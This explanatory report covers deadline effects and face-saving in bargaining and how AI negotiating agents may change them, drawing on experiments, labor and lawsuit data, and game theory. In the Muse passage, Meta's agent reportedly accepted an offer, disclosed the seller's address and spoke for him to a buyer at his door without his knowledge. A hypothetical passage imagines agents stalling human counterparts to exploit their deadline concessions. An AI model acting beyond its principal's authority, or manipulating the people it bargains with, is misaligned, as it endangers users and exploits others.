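# Deadlines and face-saving when AI agents negotiate for people

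## Basic terms of bargaining and delegation

Bargaining is the process by which parties who could all gain from a deal settle its terms, as when employers and unions negotiate wages or landlords and tenants negotiate rent. People tend to settle just before the deadline, often on terms they could have had much earlier. Researchers call this clustering of agreements the deadline effect. People also sometimes refuse terms that would leave them better off, because accepting would make them look weak. A face-saving holdout is a refusal of this kind, made to protect face, the image of competence and strength that a person claims before others.

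Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of the bargaining for firms and private people, including making offers, arguing for them and closing deals. A model does not get tired or have colleagues to be embarrassed in front of, but it was trained on text written by people with the usual human habits. It is therefore unclear what happens to the deadline effect and to face when a model negotiates.

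### A machine for sale

Suppose a seller will take no less than $60 for a used machine, and a buyer will pay no more than $100. The offer period ends at 5 pm, and if they have not agreed by then, neither gains anything.

The $60 and the $100 are reservation values, the worst terms each party would accept rather than have no deal. The $40 gap between them is the surplus, the total gain from making a deal. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, which add up to 40 whatever the price. At $75, the seller gets $15 of the surplus and the buyer gets $25; at $90, they get $30 and $10. Both parties therefore want a deal, but the seller wants a higher price and the buyer wants a lower one.

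An outside option is what a party gets if there is no deal. Here the seller keeps a machine that is worth $60 to her, and the buyer keeps his money. If a scrap dealer offered the seller $70, this better outside option would raise her reservation value to $70 and reduce the surplus from trading with this buyer to $30. Researchers often remove such complications. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts and set both sides' outside options to zero, so that threats to leave for a better offer would play no part.

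Normally neither side knows the other's reservation value, and each has a reason to hide its own. A buyer who knew the seller would accept $60 would offer $61. But hiding these values can also prevent a deal. If the seller insists on $90 and the buyer on $70 until the five o'clock deadline, they lose a combined gain of $40. This is an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal although one would have benefited both sides. If the machine were worth only $50 to the buyer, no price would suit both, and ending without a deal would be the right result.

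In experiments, a high rate of agreement is easy to mistake for skill. A negotiator who accepts every offer never reaches an impasse, but will also sell the machine for $45. Liang and Xu told both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money. The weakest of their three tiers of models still accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top one.

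### Deadlines, costs of delay and expiring offers

Time can press on the two parties in several ways, and everyday talk of "running out of time" blurs them.

A deadline ends the bargaining, but waiting until then doesn't reduce what a deal is worth to anyone. The surplus from the machine is $40 at noon and at 4:59 pm, and zero at 5:01.

When there is a cost of delay, the surplus shrinks while the parties talk, for example because the buyer's workshop stands idle until he has a machine. Economists usually write this as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a party multiplies its gain for every round that passes. In Liang and Xu's set-up, a profit π from a deal in round τ is worth δ^(τ−1) × π, where δ is the discount factor. With a δ of 0.9, a $20 gain is worth $18 in the second round and $16.20 in the third. With a δ of 0.4, the lowest value they used, it is worth $8 and then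 $3.20. A party with a high δ is patient. In the standard theory of alternating offers, which goes back to the economist Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, the parties' relative patience determines who gets the larger share.

An expiring offer is more limited than either, because it ends only one proposal. Suppose the seller writes at eleven that the buyer can have the machine for $85 until noon. When that offer lapses, the two can keep bargaining, the $40 is still there, and the seller can offer $85 again at five past twelve. A buyer who mistakes noon for the real deadline will think he must choose between $85 and nothing, when he has five more hours to haggle. The seller may intend to stick to noon, but the buyer has only her word for that, whereas the 5 pm close binds them both.

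A deadline can be a clock limit, which caps elapsed time (for example, by ending talks at 5 pm), or a turn limit, which caps the number of messages. The difference is small for people, who can fit only so many exchanges into an afternoon, but very large for language models. Liang and Xu allowed ten rounds, and they point out that a round takes seconds. Two programs that answer each other within five seconds could exchange 720 messages between 4 pm and 5 pm. An experiment with a ten-round cap therefore shows how language models act when they run out of turns, which may be a poor guide to how they would act at 4:55 pm with a 5 pm deadline. More basically, a program can count the turns in a written record of the conversation, but the record includes the time of day only if somebody adds it, and language models are bad at keeping track of time.

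### How an AI agent negotiates

A principal is a person or firm for whom someone else negotiates, and the agent is whoever does the negotiating. Both terms are much older than AI. A footballer with an agent is a principal, and so are the members of a trade union. In this report, an AI agent is a language model that sends offers and messages for a principal and can accept deals.

The agent's work begins with instructions, usually in ordinary prose. The seller might tell it to get as much as it can for the machine, take no less than $60, keep that figure to itself and finish before five. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in writing such instructions. The researchers had 253 people write instructions for negotiating agents, added standard directions for the exercise (including a reminder that the agent could walk away), and ran about 120,000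 negotiations between the agents. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in how well they negotiated came from the text their principals had written.

Instructions can also set how willing the agent should be to wait. This is called prompted patience, and it need not match how much delay would actually hurt the principal. A seller who badly needs cash by tonight can tell her agent to bargain as if she had all month. A human negotiator would have to do some acting to follow that instruction, but a language model needs only a sentence in its prompt or a different value for the discount factor δ.

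At each turn of the negotiation, the software gives the model its instructions and the messages so far, and the model writes the next message. The other side's model works the same way, with the same messages but its own principal's instructions. Unless the developer has added other memory, that text is the only information the agent has about the negotiation.

Prose alone is a risky way to make a contract, so many systems also ask for a structured offer, with fields for the price, the quantity and the action, such as proposing or accepting. This separates the terms from the persuasion in the message. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, a deal was made when the responding agent signalled acceptance in the action field. To establish what the agents had agreed to, Liang and Xu used another language model to extract the terms from the whole conversation, with a rule-based search of the structured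 proposals as a fallback. A check found four contracts, out of nearly ten thousand, in which GPT-4o-mini had entered the unit price instead of the payment for the whole order. Such errors were rare, but they could matter to a firm that signed one of those contracts.

An instruction to stay above $60 is only text that the model reads, and weaker models do not always follow it, as the loss-making contracts show. A principal can instead have ordinary software block any acceptance below $60. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) presents a theoretical model of trade under such software-enforced limits, which it calls machine-enforced mandates. The seller's principal may restrict discounts, the buyer's may set a spending cap, and the agents bargain within those bounds.

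### Who may say yes

The remaining choice is how much the agent may do without consulting its principal. It may have authority to accept an offer, or it may have to ask first. Commercial products already offer both arrangements, and mixtures of the two.

In corporate purchasing, the best-documented case is Pactum, a company whose agents negotiate with suppliers for large buyers. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart began using its platform in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that were too numerous for staff to handle one by one. Pactum's *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026) explains that the client's purchasing team sets price thresholds and ranges of acceptable terms beforehand. The agent can close deals within those limits and refers anything outside them to a human buyer. The fastest negotiation took 87 seconds. Pactum's customer page lists Walmart and Honeywell among more than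 50 corporate clients and credits Honeywell with over 2,500 autonomous negotiations. In an example on its product page, a supplier asks for $10,400, payable in 45 days, and the agent replies with three offers at once, each with a different trade-off between price and payment terms. Pactum's accounts of its own product are good evidence that the service exists and of how it is meant to work, but weaker evidence that it works well.

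Other firms leave final approval to a person. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics, describes a system at the shipping company Maersk that obtained better prices as it gained experience with a supplier, while a human expert approved the final agreement. CarEdge's *AI Negotiator* writes to car dealers for private customers and "brings back offers for you to approve". The customer can read every message before it goes out or let the agent run on what CarEdge calls autopilot.

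An agent's authority to act is harder to separate from its duty to ask in practice than in theory. In September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched a personal agent called Muse. Users can have it "negotiate on their behalf", according to a company post quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse asks for approval before more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Meta's executives told Axios in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that it doesn't ask every time because people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex.

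Later that month Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard. Within a day a stranger was standing outside his house late in the evening. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup, given out the address and answered "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived, all without Robb's knowledge. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), written while Meta was investigating, noted that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its authority. Robb later said, according to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026), that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse act, and that he had expected it to ask again before anyone visited. If that is right, the problem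 was the permission itself. An agent negotiating by text can accept an offer just by sending a message, so permission to send messages can amount to permission to make a deal.

An agent with a duty to ask also has to wait for a person to answer. If the deadline is 5 pm and the agent reaches $80 for the machine at 4:58, it has two minutes to consult the seller, and the deal fails if she is in a meeting. Laboratory tests mostly leave out this step. Liang and Xu excluded approval layers and human sign-off to see how the models bargain by themselves, and in Project Deal, a trial market at the AI company Anthropic, employees' agents traded real belongings with no human stepping in.

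### Three possible outcomes

When AI agents take over the sale of the machine, the two human habits could fare in three different ways.

AI agents might reproduce people's deadline and face-saving habits. Two agents with all day to negotiate might still settle at 4:58 pm, just before a 5 pm deadline. Or the seller's agent might turn down $75 at the last minute because it had said it would never go below $80, leaving the seller with an unsold machine.

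AI agents might exploit the effects of deadlines and face-saving on the people they negotiate with. An agent that is unaffected by waiting could stall a human buyer until just before the deadline, because people give way then, or word a low offer so that a proud seller can accept it without seeming to back down. In these cases the human patterns would survive, and whoever had the agent would gain from them.

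The agents might instead agree on something near $80 at one minute past nine, with nobody's pride at stake and the deadline playing no part. Companies that sell negotiating agents like this scenario. Pactum reports on one page that 82% of suppliers in a Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator, and on another that 85% did. It attributes this partly to the absence of tension and pressure. These figures don't measure when suppliers settle or what they refuse.

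The answer may differ between the two habits, and may also depend on whether the agent faces a person or another agent. A single result isn't enough to determine it. An agent that closes a deal at 4:58 pm may be imitating the people whose writing it learned from, following an instruction to be patient, or waiting because the buyer is human and likely to give in.

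## The deadline effect in human bargaining

Economists have measured how late people settle, which gives a baseline for judging whether AI agents also settle late. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, where bargaining ends for good when time runs out, and from the records of labor contracts and lawsuits.

### Late deals, short time limits and missed deadlines

*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) refers to a "high frequency" of deals before the deadline. The simplest baseline for judging whether the frequency is high is an even spread of agreements over time. If talks can last T minutes and agreements were equally likely at any moment, a share w/T of them would fall in the last w minutes. A deadline effect exists when the actual share is well above w/T.

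Suppose 100 pairs of buyers and sellers haggle from 9 am to 5 pm over machines like the one in the earlier example. Eighty pairs agree, 40 of them after 4:55. Half of the agreements then come in the last five minutes of a 480-minute day. If agreements were spread evenly over the day, about 1% would come in those five minutes.

The other 20 pairs missed the deadline. These are impasses, since each pair had $40 to gain, but the measure leaves them out because it counts only agreements. This can mislead because the records don't distinguish a pair who meant to settle at 4:59 but failed to do so in time from a pair who would never have agreed.

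Time pressure, which means having little time for the task, is different from the deadline effect. A buyer and seller with eight hours to reach a deal by 5:00 are under little time pressure in the morning, yet they may still settle at 4:59. Two people with ninety seconds are under a lot of time pressure and may settle in twenty. Experimenters vary time pressure by changing the time limit. They can then measure whether a pair fails to agree before the deadline and how many seconds a pair takes to agree. *Bargaining and Deadlines* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2025), the public registration of a new experiment, lists these two outcomes separately.

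### Bargaining over lottery tickets

The classic evidence comes from experiments that the economist Alvin Roth and several colleagues began in 1979. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes the game. Two players each have their own prize, for example $20 for one and $5 for the other, and they bargain over how to divide a set of lottery tickets. A player who gets 40% of the tickets has a 40% chance of winning his prize. If the players don't agree in the allotted time, both get nothing.

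Theories of bargaining start from how much each party values each possible deal. An experimenter can't observe this when players divide money, because one student may care more about $10 than another or be more afraid of risk. The tickets solve this problem because a player can only win his prize or get nothing. If the value of the prize to him is set at 1 and the value of nothing at 0, then on the standard theory of choice under risk, a share *p* of the tickets is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* to him, whatever he thinks of money or risk. The experimenter therefore knows what every deal is worth to both sides. The classical theories imply that it should make no difference whether a player knows the size of the other's prize.

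Knowing the other player's prize made a large difference. Players who knew only their own prize tended to split the tickets almost equally. When both players knew both prizes, the agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, so the player with the smaller prize got more of the tickets. With prizes of $20 and $5, an equal split is worth $10 on average to the first player and $2.50 to the second. If the first player gets 20% of the tickets and the second gets 80%, the split is worth $4 on average to each.

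Later experiments varied what players knew and expected. In one that stated the prizes in chips, players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not their value in money, went back to roughly equal splits. Another, with the $20 and $5 prizes, varied what each player knew about the prizes and whether players knew what their opponents knew. The terms of agreement depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes, and impasses were more common when players were unsure what the other side knew. Roth and Schoumaker then manipulated what players expected of their opponents, and players with different expectations received different payoffs.

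So the terms of the deals were easy to shift, and the rate of impasse shifted too, but the timing was much harder to shift. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found that almost half of the agreements in games of this kind came in the last 30 seconds before the deadline. Over half of these late agreements came in the last five seconds, and over half of that smaller group came in the last second.

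Multiplying the shares shows that about one agreement in four (half of a half) came in the last five seconds, and about one in eight (half of that again) came in the last second. An eighth is a fair estimate because one share was "almost half" and the other two were "over half", so the rounding errors partly cancel. If agreements were spread evenly over a ten-minute game, one in 600 would come in the last second, so the actual share was about 75 times as large.

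In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) similarly summarize the 1988 result as showing that the concentration of agreements near the end is far more robust to changes in the set-up than other features of the outcome. They also found late agreements in a quite different game, in which one player makes a series of rising offers that the other can accept or refuse.

The lottery games do favour lateness in one way, because players lose nothing by waiting unless they wait too long. Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky (2005) found earlier agreements in bargaining where the amount to be divided shrank from period to period. But even when there is no penalty for delay, the standard models of bargaining mostly predict that rational players will settle at once, so economists have had to look for other explanations of the delay.

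### Labor contracts and lawsuits

Students playing for small prizes might treat the last second as part of the fun, but many unions and employers also settle at the last moment, presumably not for fun. *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) reports that 31% of 5,002 labor negotiations ended in a settlement on the deadline, even though such talks can run for months.

Lawsuits show a similar pattern. Gneezy and colleagues cite a sample of Arizona civil cases from Williams (1983) in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% settled on the day of the trial. If cases took two years to come to trial and settlements were spread evenly over that time, about 4% would fall in the last 30 days.

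However, the court figures are harder to interpret than the laboratory ones. Players in the lottery games learn nothing new in the last second, but as a trial approaches, lawyers learn more about the evidence and the largest legal bills come due. Both sides would therefore have reason to settle late even if neither was trying to outwait the other.

A different weakness of labor deadlines is that the parties can move them. The contract between the WNBA, the American women's professional basketball league, and its players' union was due to expire on November 30, 2025, after one extension. Minutes before the deadline, the two sides agreed on a second extension, to January 9, as Front Office Sports reported in *WNBA and Players Agree to Push Back CBA Deadline to January*. They did not settle by then either. *WNBA Tells Players Season Will Be Delayed Without Labor Deal*, from the same outlet,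 reports that they had missed several deadlines in more than a year of talks, and that the league had told players the season would start late without a deal by March 10, 2026. This date was harder to move because the league still had to fit in free agency and two drafts before training camps opened in mid-April, and the first games were set for May 8.

Cases like this make a share such as 31% hard to interpret. If the parties sign a contract in January, they have missed the November deadline but met the extended one. They also agreed to the extension in the final minutes, yet a researcher who counts only finished contracts would record November 30 as a missed deadline. Field figures are therefore good evidence that people settle at the last moment outside the laboratory, but they don't measure the size of the effect precisely and may understate it.

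### Ten minutes, ninety seconds or forty-five

In *Bargaining under Time Pressure from Deadlines*, Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019) tested what happens when the time limit itself changes, with 360 students at Bilkent University in Turkey.

The students worked in anonymous pairs, playing the heads of two departments who had to divide a salary budget. They first took a 50-question general knowledge quiz and learned which of them had scored higher. The instructions said that the company had previously divided a budget of 21,000 points by paying the better performer 14,000 and the other 7,000. A die roll set the new budget at either 15,000 or 27,000 points. The smaller budget could not cover both of the earlier amounts.

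This gave each side a respectable argument. The higher scorer could point to the precedent and ask for two thirds. The lower scorer could answer that the quiz had no effect on how much there was to share, and ask for half. Before the bargaining, the researchers asked all the students what a neutral arbitrator would think fair. On average, the higher scorers put the higher scorer's fair share at 66%, and the lower scorers put it at 58%.

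Each pair then bargained once, sending proposals on a screen with an optional written message. Either person could accept the other's current proposal by pressing a button. If neither did so in time, both got nothing from the budget. Some pairs had ten minutes, some had 90 seconds, and a smaller group, added as a check, had 45 seconds.

With ten minutes to negotiate, 4 of 89 pairs (4.5%) ended in impasse, compared with 22 of 70 (31.4%) with 90 seconds and 8 of 21 (38.1%) with 45 seconds. The increase from 4.5% to 31.4% is unlikely to be chance, but the increase from 31.4% to 38.1% could easily be, because the 45-second group had only 21 pairs.

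Students who had only 90 seconds still bargained. Pairs with ten minutes made 11.5 proposals on average and pairs with 90 seconds made 5.2, so cutting the time by 85% reduced the number of proposals by only about half. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that 90 seconds is too short to bargain in.

The first offers explain more. Higher scorers opened by asking for 69% of the budget on average, and lower scorers opened by offering them 50%. The typical pair's opening claims therefore added up to nearly a fifth more than the budget. This gap was about the same under the ten-minute and the 90-second limit, so students with less time had to close it much faster. Among the pairs who reached a deal, those with less time didn't give up more in total between the first offer and the last.

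If that is right, the time limit should do the most damage to pairs who start furthest apart. The data suggest that it does, though Karagözoğlu and Kocher don't regard the evidence as conclusive. Only four of the ten-minute pairs failed to agree, which leaves little to compare. The evidence on timing is firmer. Under both limits, pairs with a wider gap between their first offers were more likely to settle in the last five seconds.

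The impasses look costly given the sums at stake. At the experiment's exchange rate, the two budgets were worth 60 and 108 Turkish lira, and 40 lira bought a student about a week of lunches. In the 90-second group, first offers were on average 17% of the budget apart, or about 10 lira for the smaller budget and 18 for the larger. Pairs who failed to close a gap of that size lost the whole budget.

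Pairs who agreed settled on nearly the same terms whatever the time limit. Higher scorers got 59% on average with ten minutes and 60% with 90 seconds. Exactly equal splits were somewhat less common under the shorter limit.

### Counting the pairs who never agreed

It is unclear whether the shorter limit also made the deadline effect stronger. Of all pairs, 29% of those with ten minutes reached a deal in the last five seconds, compared with 34% of those with 90 seconds, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among only the pairs who reached a deal, the figures were 31% and 50%, but this comparison leaves out the impasses, and the 90-second group had many more of them.

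The full count shows where the difference went.

| What happened | Ten minutes (89 pairs) | 90 seconds (70 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with more than five seconds left | 59 (66%) | 24 (34%) |
| Agreed in the last five seconds | 26 (29%) | 24 (34%) |
| Impasse | 4 (4.5%) | 22 (31%) |

Last-moment deals were about as common in both groups. Early deals were 32 percentage points less common under the short limit, and impasses accounted for 27 of those points. With fewer early deals, late deals made up a larger share of the total. The short limit seems to have prevented far more agreements than it delayed.

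The deadline effect remains after the recount, and only the difference between the two groups disappears. Almost three in ten of the ten-minute pairs settled in the last five seconds, which is less than 1% of their time. Whether tight deadlines strengthen the effect depends on the measure. In the ten-minute group, agreements in the last five seconds were about 37 times as common as they would be if agreements were spread evenly over the available time. In the 90-second group, they were nine times as common, but five seconds is a far larger share of 90 seconds than of ten minutes. Measured by the last tenth of the available time, the effect is stronger in the 90-second group, with 73% of agreements in that period compared with 41% in the ten-minute group.

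### Do people give way when time is short?

An older meta-analysis, *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998), combined the results of many earlier studies. In most of the experiments, people under more time pressure made more concessions and cooperated more, though the effect varied with the incentives and the number of issues being negotiated. On that evidence, a mediator who wants a deal should set a tight deadline, but the Bilkent experiment suggests that this could make the talks fail.

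The two findings concern different things, so both can be true. In the machine example, the seller asks $90 and the buyer offers $70. If each concedes a dollar every six minutes, they meet at $80 after an hour. If they have only ten minutes, and the pressure makes them concede three times as fast, each moves by $5. When time runs out they are at $85 and $75, with no deal despite their faster concessions.

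Something like this seems to have happened at Bilkent. Pairs who reached a deal under the 90-second limit took 78 seconds on average, while those with ten minutes took 395. Both groups gave up about as much, so the pairs with less time conceded roughly five times as fast. This comparison covers only pairs who reached a deal, so it can't show how fast the others were conceding when time ran out.

The kind of negotiation also matters. Many older experiments paid participants little or nothing for their results, and some let both sides gain by trading one issue against another. At Bilkent, participants had to divide a single sum of real money, and there were two competing ideas of what was fair. People under pressure plausibly give way readily on points they don't much care about but hold out for what they think they have earned.

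The other experiments don't all agree either. Carnevale and Lawler (1986) and Mosterd and Rutte (2000) found fewer agreements under time pressure, as at Bilkent. But Alberti and colleagues (2017) found more impasses when bargainers had more time, because they conceded less. Less time makes people more willing to concede but gives them fewer chances to do so, and which effect is stronger probably depends on how far apart they start. This evidence doesn't support a rule that shorter deadlines always help or always hurt.

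Time pressure can also make people refuse offers outright. Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003) tested this in *Bargaining under Time Pressure in an Experimental Ultimatum Game*. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. The players don't trade concessions, so slow concessions can't explain a failure to agree. Responders under a tight time limit rejected about 60% of offers, while those with plenty of time rejected 20%. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how generous the offers were.

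But the extra refusals disappeared when people played the game repeatedly, which suggests that they came more from inexperience than from a settled wish to punish low offers. This also casts some doubt on how far the Bilkent results would apply to professional negotiators. The students there bargained only once, and Karagözoğlu and Kocher suspect that some misjudged how long an agreement would take.

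People seem to keep settling late even with practice. In the experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, participants played 25 games each and still reached agreements near the deadline. Bochet and colleagues registered an experiment, planned to run until the end of January 2026, in which each participant bargains for 20 rounds with changing partners. It tracks impasses and the timing of agreements separately, so it could show whether practice reduces impasses without changing when people settle.

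## Why people wait until the deadline

People still wait until the deadline after 25 rounds of practice, so waiting may have some benefit. Economists have proposed at least five reasons why a sensible person would wait, and more than one can apply in the same negotiation.

In Brown University's profile *Jack Fanning*, the economist explains why most models of bargaining predict an early deal. If two rational people know what terms they will settle on tomorrow, one of them can propose terms today that are slightly better for both, because settling today saves a day's delay. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the start of the negotiation. Any explanation of the deadline effect, including these five, has to include a reason why this argument fails.

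### The last offer as an ultimatum

Suppose the buyer and seller of the machine know each other's reservation values, $60 and $100, and haggle in whole dollars. Suppose also that neither loses anything by waiting, and that only the seller can make an offer during the last second before 5 pm.

Backward induction means working out the last move first, then using it to work out each earlier move. In the last second the seller demands $99. The buyer can pay and gain $1, or refuse and gain nothing, so if he cares only about money, he pays. At 4:58, and even at noon, the seller turns down anything less because she knows she can get $99 at the deadline. Whoever makes the last offer gets nearly the whole surplus, here $39 out of $40.

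This argument predicts who wins better than it predicts when they settle. A buyer who can reason this far knows at noon that he will pay $99 at five, so he may as well pay it at noon. The argument also doesn't explain how the seller gets to make the last offer. The buyer wants to make it too, and if both wait until 4:59:59, neither may have time to accept the other's offer, leaving them without a deal.

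The fight over the last word may itself explain the delay. Simsek and Yildiz trace late agreements to optimism, with each side expecting its bargaining power to improve until something corrects its beliefs. Suppose the last word is worth $40, and the buyer and seller each think they have a 70% chance of getting it. Each then expects to gain $28 by waiting. No price at noon can give both of them $28, because there is only $40 to share. Near the deadline they find out who was wrong, and they settle. This explanation requires both sides to find the same situation favourable, which is plausible among negotiators.

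### A game in which the clock should reverse the result

An ordinary ultimatum game cannot test whether deadlines create ultimatums, because the proposer has the last word with or without a deadline. Gneezy and colleagues, who credit the last-word argument to Ma and Manove (1993), therefore designed a "reverse ultimatum game", in which adding a deadline should reverse the outcome.

A proposer and a responder divide 25 tokens worth five cents each. The proposer makes offers in whole tokens, and each new offer must be higher than the last. The responder can accept, reject, or wait for a better offer. The proposer may quit after any rejection, in which case both get nothing. She must keep at least one token, so the most she can offer is 24.

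In theory, the responder gets 24 tokens when there is no deadline. If he rejects 23, the proposer can quit with nothing or offer 24 and keep one, so she offers 24. Knowing this, he rejects 23 and, by the same logic, every smaller offer. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until there is no time for another offer and then offer him one token. He should take it, because the alternative is nothing.

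Ninety-six people, mostly students from Boston universities, played this game. Responders who reached a deal got an average of 13.34 tokens without a deadline, 11.48 with a three-minute limit and 10.52 with a one-minute limit. Deadlines lowered responders' earnings, as predicted, but by two or three tokens instead of 23. The shorter limit also helped proposers more than the longer one, although in theory responders should get one token under either limit.

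The timing fits the theory better. With a one-minute limit, 87.5% of agreements came in the last 10 seconds. With a three-minute limit, 75.6% came in the last 20 seconds. With no limit, 42% came within the first 40 seconds, so the players evidently didn't need the extra time to reach a deal. Responders usually accepted within a few seconds of the final proposal, which means the proposers were the ones waiting.

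Fairness seems to explain why the proposers gained so little. In the games without a deadline, no proposer quit after the responder rejected an offer below 12 tokens, but about one in five quit after a rejected offer of 13. Under the theory, quitting is irrational, since a proposer who raised her offer to 14 would still keep 11 tokens, and one who quit got none. But because some proposers quit, a responder who turned down 13 in the hope of 14 could expect only 0.805 × 14, or about 11.3 tokens, so he did better to take the 13.

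Competition weakened this restraint. In another version, the proposer could drop the first responder and start again with a second. The average accepted offer was 10.60 tokens without a deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute limit, falling to 7.07 in the last five of the 25 games with the limit. Players also took longer to agree in later games, so they seem to have been learning to use the time limit.

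The experiment is good evidence that people delay so they can make an ultimatum when the rules allow it. In ordinary haggling, though, both sides can make offers, and neither is guaranteed the last word. Under the theory, responders should also never accept early, but many accepted long before the deadline.

### Waiting to learn how keen the buyer is

If the parties don't know each other's reservation values, waiting can reveal information about those values. Suppose the seller asks $65, and one buyer would pay up to $100 and another up to $70. Both expect the price to fall to $63 in an hour, but the delay would reduce each side's gain by a tenth. The first buyer would gain $35 by buying now and 0.9 × $37 = $33.30 by waiting, so he buys now. The second would gain $5 by buying now and 0.9 × $7 = $6.30 by waiting, so he waits.

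Keen buyers are less willing to wait, so a buyer can show that he isn't keen by waiting. Economists call this signalling. A seller can exploit the same difference by starting with a high price and lowering it slowly, so that keen buyers pay more. Economists call this screening.

None of this yet explains a rush at the deadline. In the older theory, a seller who can cut her price at any moment has trouble screening buyers at all. Even keen buyers wait because they know another cut is coming, so she has to lower her price quickly. If she can revise it often enough, she sells almost immediately at a low price.

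Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2013), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information*, showed that a deadline commits a seller to her last offer, because she has no time left to make a lower one. She couldn't make that commitment by herself.

Suppose the seller knows only that the machine is worth between $60 and $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. Waiting all day reduces each side's gain by about a tenth, and missing the deadline leaves both with nothing. The model then gives an opening price of about $78, which falls to about $76 by five o'clock. Buyers who would pay more than about $92 accept during the day, because the discount isn't worth the wait. Those who would pay between $76 and $92 wait and accept the final offer. The rest never buy, though all of them would have gained from a price just above $60.

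Out of 100 such buyers, about 19 settle during the day. About half of the other 81 settle at the last moment, and the rest never reach a deal. Despite her price cuts, the seller earns no more on average than if she had waited until five o'clock to make a single offer.

The size of the rush depends on what happens after the deadline. If the buyer and seller could trade the next morning without losing anything, a final offer would put no pressure on the buyer and there would be no rush. If half the gain from trading remained and they shared it equally, about 40% of the buyers still waiting would accept the final offer, compared with half if nothing remained. A worse fallback leads to more deals overall, and a larger share of them happen at the deadline.

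This explanation requires hidden information, but the late rush in Roth's lottery games persisted when the experimenters changed what the players knew. When both players know both prizes, it is hard to see what they could be screening for. The experiment registered by Bochet and colleagues should give a clearer answer because it compares buyers and sellers whose values are private with others whose values are public.

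### Passing for someone who never yields

Suppose the seller insists on $90 and the buyer insists on $70. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to quit loses. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) builds a theory of bargaining on this kind of contest.

In the model, there is a small chance that the other party is obstinate, meaning that he always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A reasonable seller can pretend to be obstinate. She can't safely try a compromise, because once she lowers her price from $90, the buyer knows she was pretending, while she still doesn't know whether he is. She then accepts his terms almost immediately. Her real choice at any moment is therefore to hold out or give in completely.

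Suppose there is no deadline and each side loses a tenth of its gain for every day that passes. If the buyer gives in, he pays $90 and gains $10. If the seller gives in first, he pays $70 and gains $30. Waiting one more day costs him $1, and winning is worth an extra $20, so waiting is worthwhile if the seller has at least a 5% chance of giving in that day. If her chance were higher than 5%, he would never give in, and if it were lower, he would give in at once. In equilibrium, where each side's plan is the best reply to the other's, both give in at a steady rate of 5% a day.

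The general formula follows the same logic. If the seller demands a share *a* of the surplus, the buyer demands a share *b*, and the buyer's gain shrinks at a rate *r*, then the seller gives in at the rate *r*(1 − *a*)/(*a* + *b* − 1). In this example, *a* and *b* are both 0.75 and *r* is 0.1, so the seller's rate is 0.05.

Holding out also builds a reputation for obstinacy, since only reasonable people ever give in. If the buyer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the seller is obstinate, his estimate rises to about 17% after ten days of stalemate and to 45% after 30 days. After about 46 days he is certain, because every reasonable seller would have given in by then.

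The model therefore explains why people hold out, but it has no deadline, and its agreements are spread over weeks. Fanning added a deadline and assumed that neither side knows exactly when it will arrive. According to Brown University, he became interested in the subject when the US Congress nearly let the government default in the summer of 2011, before reaching a deal just in time.

The effect is easiest to see when waiting has no other drawback. Suppose the talks will end at some moment between 4:55 and 5:05, each equally likely. Until 4:55, holding out carries no risk. At 4:55, the talks have a one in ten chance of ending within the next minute, and if they are still going at 5:03, the chance is one in two. The buyer is risking $10 to win an extra $20, so he holds out only if the seller is at least half as likely to give in as the talks are to end. For him to keep holding out, her chance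 of giving in has to rise from about 5% a minute at 4:55 to about 25% a minute at 5:03. Deals bunch up in the last minutes, and some pairs run out of time. This is brinkmanship, in which each side lets the shared risk of impasse grow in the hope that the other will yield first.

Fanning found that nearly all agreements in the model come either at the start, when the side in the weaker position may give in, or close to the deadline. The deadline in that model is uncertain, but Fanning (2016), in the *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"*, obtained the same pattern with a known, fixed deadline when an agreed deal takes an unpredictable time to carry out. His example is the last day sports teams can trade players, when two teams can agree before midnight and still lose the deal because one of them doesn't finish the paperwork in time.

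A deadline can also change how the surplus is divided. In Abreu and Gul's model, when obstinate people are very rare and differ widely in what they demand, patience determines the shares. If the buyer is twice as impatient as the seller, the seller gets two thirds of the surplus and the price is about $87. In Fanning's model, which has a deadline and obstinate people who stick to fixed demands, the price is $80 however impatient either side is. This is the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

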